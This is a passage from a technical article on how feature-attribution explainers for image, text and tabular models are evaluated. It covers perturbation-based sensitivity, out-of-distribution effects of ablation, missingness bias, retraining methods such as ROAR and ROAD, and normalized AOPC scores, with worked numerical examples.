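5. If the prediction flipped, try a smaller radius, and otherwise a larger one. A binary search narrows this down to the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.

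The attack can miss a flip that exists, so the estimate may be higher than the true minimum. Yin and colleagues repeat the search for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens and report the area under the resulting curve.

They tested explainers on BERT with 200 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative movie-review sentences, and averaged over three training runs:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Minimum-perturbation sensitivity (lower is better) |
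|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 |

All four explainers beat the random ranking on both measures, but their order differs between the two. Plain gradients do better than occlusion on minimum-perturbation sensitivity (0.546 to 0.655) and worse on comprehensiveness (0.371 to 0.498). The mismatch is larger on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network for text, where plain gradients have a comprehensiveness of 0.196, barely above the random ranking's 0.162 and far below the 0.606 of integrated gradients. Their minimum-perturbation sensitivity is 3.448, which is better than 4.500 for integrated gradients and 5.394 for the random ranking.

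Hsieh and colleagues found a similar pattern for photographs from the ImageNet dataset. On the version where lower is better, plain gradients scored 45.53 and a random ranking scored 56.11. Occlusion and SHAP both did worse than the random ranking, scoring 58.46 and 60.02.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the measures define importance. Yin and colleagues give the example of a sentence that a model classifies as positive although it contains the verb "hate". Removing "hate" barely affects the prediction, so ranking it highly does little for an explainer's comprehensiveness score. But pushing its embedding towards something more negative might flip the prediction, so ranking it highly does help on minimum-perturbation sensitivity. Explainers do well on that measure by finding words that could overturn the prediction as well as words that support it.

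Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that plain gradients do well because they don't depend on a reference value. Another possible reason is that the test uses projected gradient descent, which follows gradients and so relies on the same kind of information as the explainer. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, avoid gradient-based attacks in their test because these could bias comparisons with explainers like LIME and SHAP. The published scores don't show how much of plain gradients' advantage comes from this overlap with the test.

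Small changes have a clear practical advantage when removal would break the input. Yin and colleagues also tested a dependency parser, a model that identifies which words in a sentence attach to which others. The similarity between its outputs before and after the change was 0.79 to 0.82 when they removed words and 0.95 to 0.96 when they perturbed embeddings. However, a perturbed embedding may not match any real word, so the input is still artificial.

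With the new measure, a large value can still mean either a bad ranking or a robust model. Suppose the features in the two additive models could take any value, and the prediction flipped once the output fell below 0.50, a drop of just over 0.40. Flipping it would take a change of about 0.40/0.40 = 1 in A alone, or about 0.40/0.05 = 8 in D alone. The backwards ranking DCBA therefore scores about 8 at k = 1, and so does every correct ranking of the 16-feature model. Raw values from different models aren't comparable either. For example, the random ranking scores 0.853 on BERT and 5.394 on the BiLSTM.

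### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

In research on the stability of explanations, sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and lower is better. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, use two versions based on work by Yeh and colleagues (2019). They make 20 slightly altered copies of each table row, rerun the explainer on them, and record the average and largest change in its values. An explainer that gave the same values for every input would get a perfect score without explaining anything. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, extend the idea to bigger changes that leave the prediction the same. For example, if shifting a heart recording in time doesn't change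 the model's prediction, the highlighted part of the recording should shift with it.

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, tests an explainer's values instead of its ranking. It requires the values of any n features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed together. Edin and colleagues point out that this is impossible for some models. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of two features is present, removing just one changes nothing, so each should have a value of 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so their values should add up to 1.

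The sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed along with integrated gradients is a rule, not a score. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the model's output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero value. Plain gradients can break this rule where the output has levelled off.

Manna and Sett's adversarial sensitivity compares an explainer's word rankings for two nearly identical texts that the model classifies differently. They create these pairs by replacing words with similar ones, altering characters, or changing details like names and places. The score runs from 0 if the two rankings have the same order to 1 if the order is reversed. They argue that the model's reasoning must differ between the two texts, so a faithful explainer should rank the words differently, and a higher score is better. With word replacements on BERT and SST-2, LIME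 scored 0.74 and plain gradients scored 0.17. Two unrelated random rankings would score about 0.5 on average, so an explainer that ignored the model would score higher than plain gradients. Manna and Sett therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and use the test mainly to reject unfaithful explainers.

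## Does a score change because information is lost or because the input is unfamiliar?

The score usually changes for both reasons, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed. Ablation removes information, but it also creates an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with black squares in it. The model's response to such an out-of-distribution input may have little to do with the missing features. Researchers have tried to solve this with better replacement values, retraining and corrections to the model's output, but most of these methods also change the model being tested.

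### The objection and a reply

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs. It classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on photographs altered in the same way, classified 63.53% of the altered test photographs correctly. So the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures. Since removing random pixels can sharply reduce accuracy, a sharp fall after removing the pixels an explainer ranks highest does not show that those pixels were important.

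Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity doesn't arise for a single trained model, because if the tester replaces some features and the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change. Training on such inputs would produce a different model, and whether that model would handle them better is a separate question.

A small experiment by Hooker and colleagues helps to show where the two positions differ. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without refitting, the model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. When they refitted the model after each removal, accuracy held up until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

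Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining got the ranking wrong, but the formula for their data allows another reading. All the features share a source of random noise, which is about ten times as strong as the signal in the four informative features. A linear model can use the other 12 to estimate this noise and subtract it, so the fitted model depends on them. The test without retraining detects this dependence, while retraining shows that a model could do just as well without those 12 features. *GANMEX* (2020), which generates replacement images with a neural network, makes a similar distinction, in that removal without retraining measures a particular model, while retraining reveals more about which features matter in the dataset.

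Hase and colleagues still object to out-of-distribution inputs, but their reason is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone uses a sentiment dictionary to train the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester removes a word by replacing it with a MASK token. The altered input is always a lone MASK token. BERT's general training included this token, but never with a sentiment label, so the model's output depends largely on the random starting weights and on design choices.

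Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the MASK token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The sensitivity for "superb" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. This example is extreme because nothing familiar remains in the input after masking. In a longer text, the remaining words are familiar, so the effect should be smaller, but we can't tell from this argument how much smaller.

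### A bias towards certain classes

Unfamiliar inputs often push predictions in a consistent direction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm with some patches missing as a crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. The network seemed to be classifying the mask instead of what was left of the picture.

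This was missingness bias, and it appeared whatever order the patches were removed in. The network quickly changed its predictions even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original class.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after ablation. If p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of randomly ablated inputs, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

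Missingness bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

The bias is 0 if the share of scans assigned to each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier assigns a quarter of the complete scans to each of four classes. After ablation, it assigns 70% to "no tumor" and 10% to each of the three kinds of tumor. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25), or about 0.45.

The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If ablation changed as many predictions from "no tumor" to "tumor" as from "tumor" to "no tumor", the share of each prediction would stay the same and the bias would be 0. The measure can also count reasonable predictions as bias, since a model should probably answer "no tumor" when a black patch covers the tumor.

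That explanation does not fit the brain scan that Sridhar and colleagues use as their main example. Their classifier correctly predicted "tumor" for the complete scan and for a version that kept only part of the relevant area. When they masked patches unrelated to the tumor, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. Across the dataset, the shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumors are most likely to be.

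Such a shift can make a removal test useless for comparing rankings. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from photographs and recorded how often the ResNet-50 changed its prediction. They compared a random order with LIME rankings from the same network, a copy trained from another random seed, and a different kind of network. Predictions changed at about the same rate under all four rankings. The shift also affected LIME itself, because LIME works by masking patches. When they ran it with eight replacement colors, the top patches for one color agreed with those for another hardly more than random selections would.

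The tie with the random ranking could therefore mean that the test was bad, that LIME was bad, or both. Jain and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out at random. On this network the rankings got different scores, and the LIME ranking computed on the network itself scored best. But because they had rerun LIME on the new network, the LIME rankings may have improved along with the test.

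### Choosing a replacement value

The obvious way to reduce the problem is to replace features with something more familiar to the model. Hase and colleagues compared five options for text. They trained ten copies each of two similar models, BERT and RoBERTa, on SNLI and SST-2, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for every option, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. They took higher accuracy to mean that the altered texts were more familiar to the model.

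| Option | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the model cannot use it | Among the best two |
| MASK token | A MASK token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Slice out | It disappears and the text gets shorter | Up to 4.72 points below attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros takes the place of its embedding | Up to 10.45 points below MASK token (BERT, SST-2) |
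| Marginalize | A language model fills the gap in many ways, and the tester averages the predictions | Regularly more than 10 points below the best option |

The ERASER benchmark uses the "slice out" option, deleting tokens, so a common choice for text is not the least disruptive one. The poor result for marginalizing is more surprising, because it is the only option that fills the gaps with real words. One possible reason is that the new words add evidence. If "terrible" is removed from a review, the language model may well replace it with "wonderful", which could change the classifier's prediction.

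Accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether the input is familiar, because it can also stay high when a replacement fails to remove the information. Jain and colleagues found that blurring patches instead of blacking them out reduced the bias. But they could still roughly tell what a photograph showed even when all of it was blurred.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested 11 image replacements, including noise, constant colors, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions that preserve some of the image's frequencies. They measured how much information each replacement removed by how far the model's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) shrank. They measured unfamiliarity by the distance between the model's internal representation of the altered image and the nearest representation of a training image. The existing replacements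 that removed more information also produced less familiar images, and none removed much information while keeping the image familiar.

They also tracked unfamiliarity along the deletion and insertion curves. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, because that curve starts without the real image. This probably affects sufficiency too, since keeping only the top few features produces the same kind of image as the first steps of insertion. Measuring sensitivity at small k leaves most of the image intact, so unfamiliarity should affect it less.

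An image generator can fill the gap left by a removed feature with plausible content, but Picard and colleagues describe a case where this restores the information that was removed. A model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, so a good explainer ranks the snow highest. When the tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with new snow based on the rest of the picture. The model still predicts "husky", and the correct ranking gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues therefore want a replacement that does not depend on the image.

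They also want the replacement to depend on the model. Black or gray areas look empty to people, but for most of the replacements they checked, the model confidently predicted some class from an image containing only the replacement. They therefore search for an image that brings the activations feeding the model's final layer to zero while keeping the typical frequencies of real photographs. For a given degree of unfamiliarity, this removed more information than the older replacements did. The method requires access to the inside of the model and a separate search for each model, and the search may not find the best image. Because no replacement value is neutral for every model, someone could also favor a chosen explainer by changing the replacement.

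### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered images familiar through a procedure called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average.
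4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

When the model is retrained after the top-ranked features are removed, a faster fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The test covered 18 explainers on ImageNet and on datasets of food and bird photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) had seemed to work without retraining. With retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over 15 noisy copies of the image, did no better. Two of its variants, one that squares the explanations before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than the random ranking.

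The procedure takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the top-ranked pixels, so they needed 540 altered datasets and five networks for each, or 2,700 trainings. This second version, which corresponds to sufficiency, hardly distinguished between explainers, understandably, since a random tenth of the pixels was already enough for 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet, which leaves little room for a ranking to do badly. ROAR also evaluates an explainer over a whole dataset, so it gives no score for a single prediction.

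Redundant features cause another problem. Suppose every tumor scan in a hospital's archive has both a visible tumor and a small label in the corner, and the original model uses only the label. A correct ranking puts the label first. After the label is removed, the retrained model learns to use the tumor instead, and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may hold until the last redundant feature is gone, and they test several levels of removal, hoping to see where it drops. Such a drop would show that the removed features held the same information, but not which of them the original model had used.

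A fall in accuracy is arguably easier to interpret than no fall. If a new network trained without certain pixels is less accurate, those pixels were probably informative to the original network too. ROAR is therefore more convincing when it supports a ranking than when it rejects one.

### What the shape of the gap gives away

A retrained network can also learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, and the tester blacks it out. The black area is now on the left whenever the object was, so a retrained network can keep 100% accuracy without seeing any of the object. A perfect ranking then gets the worst possible ROAR score.

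They express this with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. C is the class, M is the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ is the image after the tester has filled them in:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and it is the only part a tester wants to measure. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image, and it offsets the second.

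In the left-or-right example, both classes are equally common, so knowing the class is worth one bit. The mask alone gives 1 bit about the class, and the remaining pixels add 0 bits to that. If the filling is solid black, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hides the gap completely, the altered image contains no information about the mask, so the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The retrained network would then have to guess, which is the right result for a ranking that found everything relevant.

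Rong and colleagues therefore try to hide the gaps left by removed pixels. Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise. This made the results more consistent between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first. With ROAD, retraining no longer changed the results significantly, so they skipped it, which cut computation by up to 99%. The method reduces the leak but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it, because an average of neighbors is smoother than most real image content.

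Both tests can also give a heat map a better score when it has not become more informative about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed explainers' heat maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data, such as blurring. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. On three image datasets, blurrier masks tended to do better, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. A likely reason is that blurring gathers the removed pixels into solid areas, and a network can infer a scattered pixel from its neighbors but not a whole missing region.

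This may also explain part of the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two methods that scored best seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. But the theorem does not rule out that blurring improves a ranking, because a ranking's quality can change without any loss of information. Reversing a ranking, for example, loses no information but makes it much worse. Song and colleagues show only that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

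### Training one model to handle gaps

ROAR requires training new networks for every explainer. An alternative is to train a single model on inputs with random gaps and use it to test all rankings. The shape of random gaps is unrelated to the class, so learning from it would not help the model predict the class.

Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. Each reduced copy of a text keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the complete text. This training produced the specially trained models from the previous section, which were up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced texts. It also nearly erased the differences between the replacement options. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

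Training on partial texts changed the scores greatly. With random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one, the highest average sensitivity found on the BoolQ questions fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38 on SNLI. Hase and colleagues explain that when the altered texts are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal sends its confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the change may instead have occurred because the model learned from this training to spread its reliance over more words.

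The training texts also match the test texts only approximately. Training either uses the whole text or removes at least half of its tokens at random. Sensitivity tests remove between 5% and 50% of the tokens, and an explainer selects which ones, often next to each other.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, train the model on the same kind of removal they use in the test. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training the model with one random patch missing from half of the images. To test an explainer, they remove each patch in turn and record how far the model's score for the correct class falls. They then add up the explainer's values within each patch and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the falls. This correlation, called the in-domain single-deletion score, is 1 if the explainer ranks the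 patches in the same order as the falls.

Their accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity. Removing the most damaging patch from each image lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.12% to 41.94%, a loss of 34 points. After the extra training, accuracy fell from 76.92% to 53.97%, a loss of 23 points. If the training only made gaps familiar, about a third of the original loss came from unfamiliarity. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels, retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, or more than four fifths. The two experiments differ in many ways, but their results fit the expectation that the problem grows with the amount removed.

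Making the gaps familiar also changed which explainers did best. Over the explainers tested, the rankings with and without the extra training had a correlation of 0.89. Methods that build a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layers led when gaps were unfamiliar, and a version of integrated gradients led when they were familiar. The choice of replacement hardly mattered after training: scores with black patches had rank correlations of 0.99 with scores for random noise and 0.96 with scores for blurring. (The "black" patches are zeros after the usual rescaling of the pixel values.)

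The extra training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50. The main limitation is that the test removes only one patch at a time. If two patches each contain enough evidence for the prediction, removing either changes nothing, and both look unimportant. Sufficiency and sensitivity at larger k can detect such combinations, but they require the larger gaps that this method avoids.

Some models can leave out parts of an input without extra training. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them as a set, so a tester can drop some of them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the model mostly kept its prediction or chose a related class, and its own LIME ranking clearly beat the others. Training the model with missing patches made little difference. Testers get this benefit only if they actually drop the patches. The brain-scan classifier that mistook a visible tumor for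 healthy tissue was also a vision transformer, but its testers had used black patches.

Built-in handling of missing features is not always reliable either. XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, accepts missing values directly, but Sridhar and colleagues found that relying on this could make the bias worse on two medical datasets.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the solution into training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring words that a MASK token has replaced. It therefore learns to treat MASK as a missing word, and the token is already familiar when someone later uses it to test an explanation. This doesn't help with a model that has already been trained another way.

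### Correcting only the output

The correction that Sridhar and colleagues apply to a trained model's outputs, called MCal, is one linear formula for the list of logits z:

R(z) = Wz + b

W is a table of weights with one row and one column per class, and b has one number per class. For the brain scans, which have four classes, this makes 16 + 4 = 20 numbers to learn. Learning them from ablated scans, as described in the previous section, is a convex problem, so standard training methods won't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Each timed training run took at most five seconds.

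If the bias only adds too much to the logit for "healthy", a correction of this kind can subtract the excess. MCal often did as well as retraining or better, which Sridhar and colleagues take as a sign that the bias is superficial. The comparison was slightly uneven because MCal used a separate correction for each ablation level, while the retrained model had to cover all levels. With a single correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining. On the brain scans, retraining had the best result of any method, with a remaining bias of 0.00067.

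Correcting the output cannot distinguish an ablated scan with a visible tumor from one without if the model gives both the same logits. The method also needs access to the logits, which some commercial models do not provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. A lower bias does not show that the rankings have improved, for the same reason that the lower sensitivity on the corrected model did not.

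### Is it still the model that needed explaining?

A common objection to these fixes is that they explain the wrong model. Hooker and colleagues themselves point out that ROAR's networks have the same architecture as the original but are not the same model. Jain and colleagues add that a conclusion about a retrained substitute might not hold for the original.

One might hope that two models that agree on all ordinary inputs would also get the same scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that this depends on the replacement values. Let f and g be two models whose outputs always lie between −B and B. Let D be the largest difference between them on realistic inputs, and Q the probability that an input is still realistic after the tester has filled in the removed features. The difference between their outputs on the ablated input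 is then at most:

D × Q + 2B × (1 − Q)

If the filled-in input is always realistic, Q is 1, and models that agree on real data must also agree after ablation. If it is never realistic, as with black squares on a photograph, Q is 0 and the limit is 2B, which holds for any two such models. Two models can then agree on every real photograph and still have completely different sensitivity scores.

This result supports the objection, because equal accuracy on complete inputs does not show that a retrained model is a fair substitute. But it also weakens the case for testing the original model with black squares. The model's behavior on real photographs does not determine how it reacts to black squares, so we may learn little from the scores about its ordinary predictions. In theory, the solution is to draw replacements from what could realistically appear next to the remaining features. But it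 is hard to estimate what could appear there, and the husky example shows that a realistic replacement can restore the decisive evidence.

Hesse and colleagues measured how much their extra training changed a model. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original ResNet-50 and the tuned one, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network with a different design. Heat maps from one explainer differed by 0.047 on average for the first pair and 0.193 for the second. Randomly chosen channels in the tuned network's last convolutional layer also responded to roughly the same images as before.

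The tuned network is clearly closer to the original than an unrelated one is, but that is an easy standard to meet. The difference of 0.049 is still more than a third of the gap between two architectures. A better comparison would be a second ResNet-50 trained from another random seed. When Jain and colleagues tested a vision transformer, LIME rankings from a second model that differed only in its seed did worse than the model's own. Even models with the same design and training data can therefore need different explanations.

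How much the objection matters depends on which model people use. Hase and colleagues intend the specially trained model to be used for predictions as well as explained. If a hospital deploys that model, it is testing the model it uses, and the objection no longer applies. The same is true of MCal if the hospital bases its diagnoses on the corrected outputs. With a separate correction for each ablation level, however, sensitivity subtracts one corrected model's output from another's, so part of the score may come from switching models.

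ROAR is the least suitable repair when an auditor has to explain a model already in use, because it trains new networks for every ranking and every level of removal. A light correction or brief extra training is easier to defend if the auditor checks how much it changes the model's predictions on complete inputs. The auditor can also leave the model unchanged, remove only a few features at a time, and repeat the test with several replacement values and a random ranking. If the random ranking scores as well as the explainer's, as it did for LIME on the ResNet-50, the test cannot show whether the explainer's ranking identifies important features.

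## How do a model's own workings limit the scores?

When features interact, one of the scores may not distinguish a good selection of features from a bad one. The way a model combines its features also sets the best and worst scores that any ranking can reach, and the worst possible ranking for one model can outscore the best possible ranking for another. Rescaling each score to the model's possible range makes models easier to compare, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't remove every effect of the model.

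### Redundant and jointly necessary features

Suppose a model's output is

f = 0.10 + 0.80 × (A or B)

The output is 0.90 if A, B or both are present and 0.10 if neither is. A third feature, C, has no effect. Another model has "and" in place of "or", so it reaches 0.90 only if A and B are both present. A and B are redundant in the "or" model and jointly necessary in the "and" model. In either case a good ranking puts both of them above C. The scores depend on which features are at the top:

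| Top features | "Or": Suff | "Or": Sens | "And": Suff | "And": Sens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the "or" model, sufficiency can't separate the pair AB from the pair AC, because A alone keeps the output at 0.90. Sensitivity can separate them, because B still supports the prediction when A and C are removed. In the "and" model, the prediction fails whenever A is removed, so sensitivity is 0.80 for both pairs. Only sufficiency separates them there, because keeping A and C without B is not enough to preserve the prediction.

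With a single top feature, the roles are reversed. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish A from the useless C in the "or" model, and sufficiency doesn't distinguish them in the "and" model. Which score fails depends on both the cut-off and the model, and a tester rarely knows in advance how the features interact. This is the best reason to report both scores, though reporting both would be pointless for an additive model.

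Zhou and Shah give the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" as an example of redundancy in text. Removing any one of the three adjectives doesn't change the prediction, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency also remove several words at once.

That helps only if the tester removes enough words. Suppose a classifier needs only one of the three adjectives, and its confidence falls by 0.80 when all three are removed. The review has seven words, so the ERASER benchmark's five bins, rounded up to whole words, remove one, one, one, two and four words. Only the last bin removes all three adjectives. ERASER's average also includes a zeroth step, which removes nothing, so a perfect ranking has an average sensitivity of 0.80/6, or 0.13, which looks poor.

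Which failure matters more depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of top features can be read to mean either that the features are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. They discuss the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. These notices must state all the principal reasons for the decision and are meant partly to help applicants see where they fell short.

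Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with a short credit history or high debts, and an applicant has both. A notice that names the credit history and some irrelevant factor has perfect sufficiency. But if the applicant builds up a longer history and reapplies, the model will still reject the application because of the debts. Sensitivity is the more useful score here because it would reveal the omission.

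Real texts contain both redundant words and jointly necessary ones. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan used RoBERTa to test words that people had marked as evidence. They dropped a growing random share of the marked words from the selection and tracked both scores. If the words are redundant, the remaining ones should still be sufficient, but sensitivity should fall sharply because the dropped words go back into the text and support the prediction. If the words are jointly necessary, sufficiency should fall sharply instead, and sensitivity should change little.

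There were signs of redundancy in two sets of movie reviews and in a collection of Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. There was joint necessity in e-SNLI and in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset where each answer requires two to four sentences of the text. These patterns fit the tasks, since an angry comment often contains several insults, and the MultiRC questions were written to need more than one sentence.

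### Perfect rankings with unequal scores

Edin and colleagues show with two linear models that even a perfect ranking can score differently on different models. All four features are present, and both outputs are 1.0:

Broad model: f = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.1C + 0.4D

Narrow model: f = 0.0A + 0.1B + 0.7C + 0.2D

The correct ranking for the broad model is DBAC. Removing the features in this order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the narrow model, the correct ranking is CDBA, and the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Edin and colleagues don't count the step with nothing removed in the average. They compute sufficiency by removing features from the bottom of the ranking upwards, which gives 0.50 for the broad model and 0.35 for the narrow one.

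Both rankings are perfect, and the narrow model does better on both scores only because it depends mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues accept that people may want models that use few features, but argue that this should be measured separately and not counted as better explanation.

Interactions change the limits too. Their other two examples are

"Or" model: f = 0.7 × (A or B) + 0.3 × (C or D)

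"And" model: f = 0.7 × (A and B) + 0.3 × (C and D)

With only four features, one can try all 24 orders of removal. The highest average fall is the best possible sensitivity, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency:

| Model | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Narrow | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| "Or" | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| "And" | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Removing features affects the "or" model less because either feature in a pair is enough on its own, while the "and" model's output drops by 0.7 as soon as A or B is removed. Their sensitivity ranges don't overlap, since the worst ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65 and the best ranking for the "or" model scores only 0.60. Someone who compared these scores without knowing the ranges would wrongly conclude that the "and" model's ranking was the better one.

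*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* provides a similar comparison on trained models, scoring the same human-marked words on each. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models tested, but on five of the six datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler methods. The scores also kept changing during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had settled. Some of these differences may be real, since models can rely on different words, but none of them can come from a change in the ranking.

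Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compare these averages across models, including one by Hase and colleagues on ordinary and specially trained classifiers. Edin and colleagues consider these studies' conclusions doubtful until someone checks them with rescaled scores.

### Rescaling to the attainable range

Their remedy is normalized AOPC. It places a ranking's score between the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal can reach on the same model and input:

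NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's algorithm uses this formula, but the equation in its text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0. With the correct formula, the perfect ranking for each model has a sensitivity of 1, calculated as (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) for the broad model and (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) for the narrow one. Both rankings get 0 for sufficiency, where lower is better.

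The limits are hard to find. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal for inputs of up to 12 features, and said this takes N! runs of the model for N features, which would be 479 million runs for 12 words. A program that stored and reused the output for each subset of words could do it in 4,096 runs. But the number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so no exact search is practical for a long text.

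For longer inputs they use beam search, which Zhou and Shah had used to generate rankings instead of grading them. To find the highest average, it works as follows:

1. Remove each feature on its own and record the fall in the output.
2. Keep the B features with the largest falls as starting points, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each starting point with every feature it has not yet removed, and add the new fall to its total.
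4. Keep the B orders with the largest totals, and repeat until no features remain.

A second search keeps the smallest totals and finds the lowest average. Searching takes about B × N² runs. With a beam of 5, a BERT model on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, took around a minute for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. A tester needs to do this only once for each model and dataset, and can reuse the limits for every explainer.

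A beam size of 5 was enough for most datasets. AG-News, a collection of news texts, needed a beam size of 1,000, although its texts are shorter than the Yelp reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that some features in AG-News have an effect only when removed together, but they did not test this.

Their own "or" model shows how that could happen. No single removal lowers its output, so all four features tie at the start. If a search with a beam of 1 starts by removing C, it will remove D next, because that lowers the output by 0.3 immediately. It ends with an average of 0.40, although removing A and B first would have given 0.60. A wider beam keeps more candidate orders until their benefits appear. Missing the true limit also distorts the normalized scores, so a good ranking can even score above 1.

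### What normalization changed

The experiments covered 12 language models, five datasets and eight explainers. The best attainable averages of about 0.3 and 0.8 mentioned earlier came from a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB movie reviews and a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. Edin and colleagues then measured how far normalization changed the order of the models under one explainer, and the order of the explainers on one model. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half the pairs:

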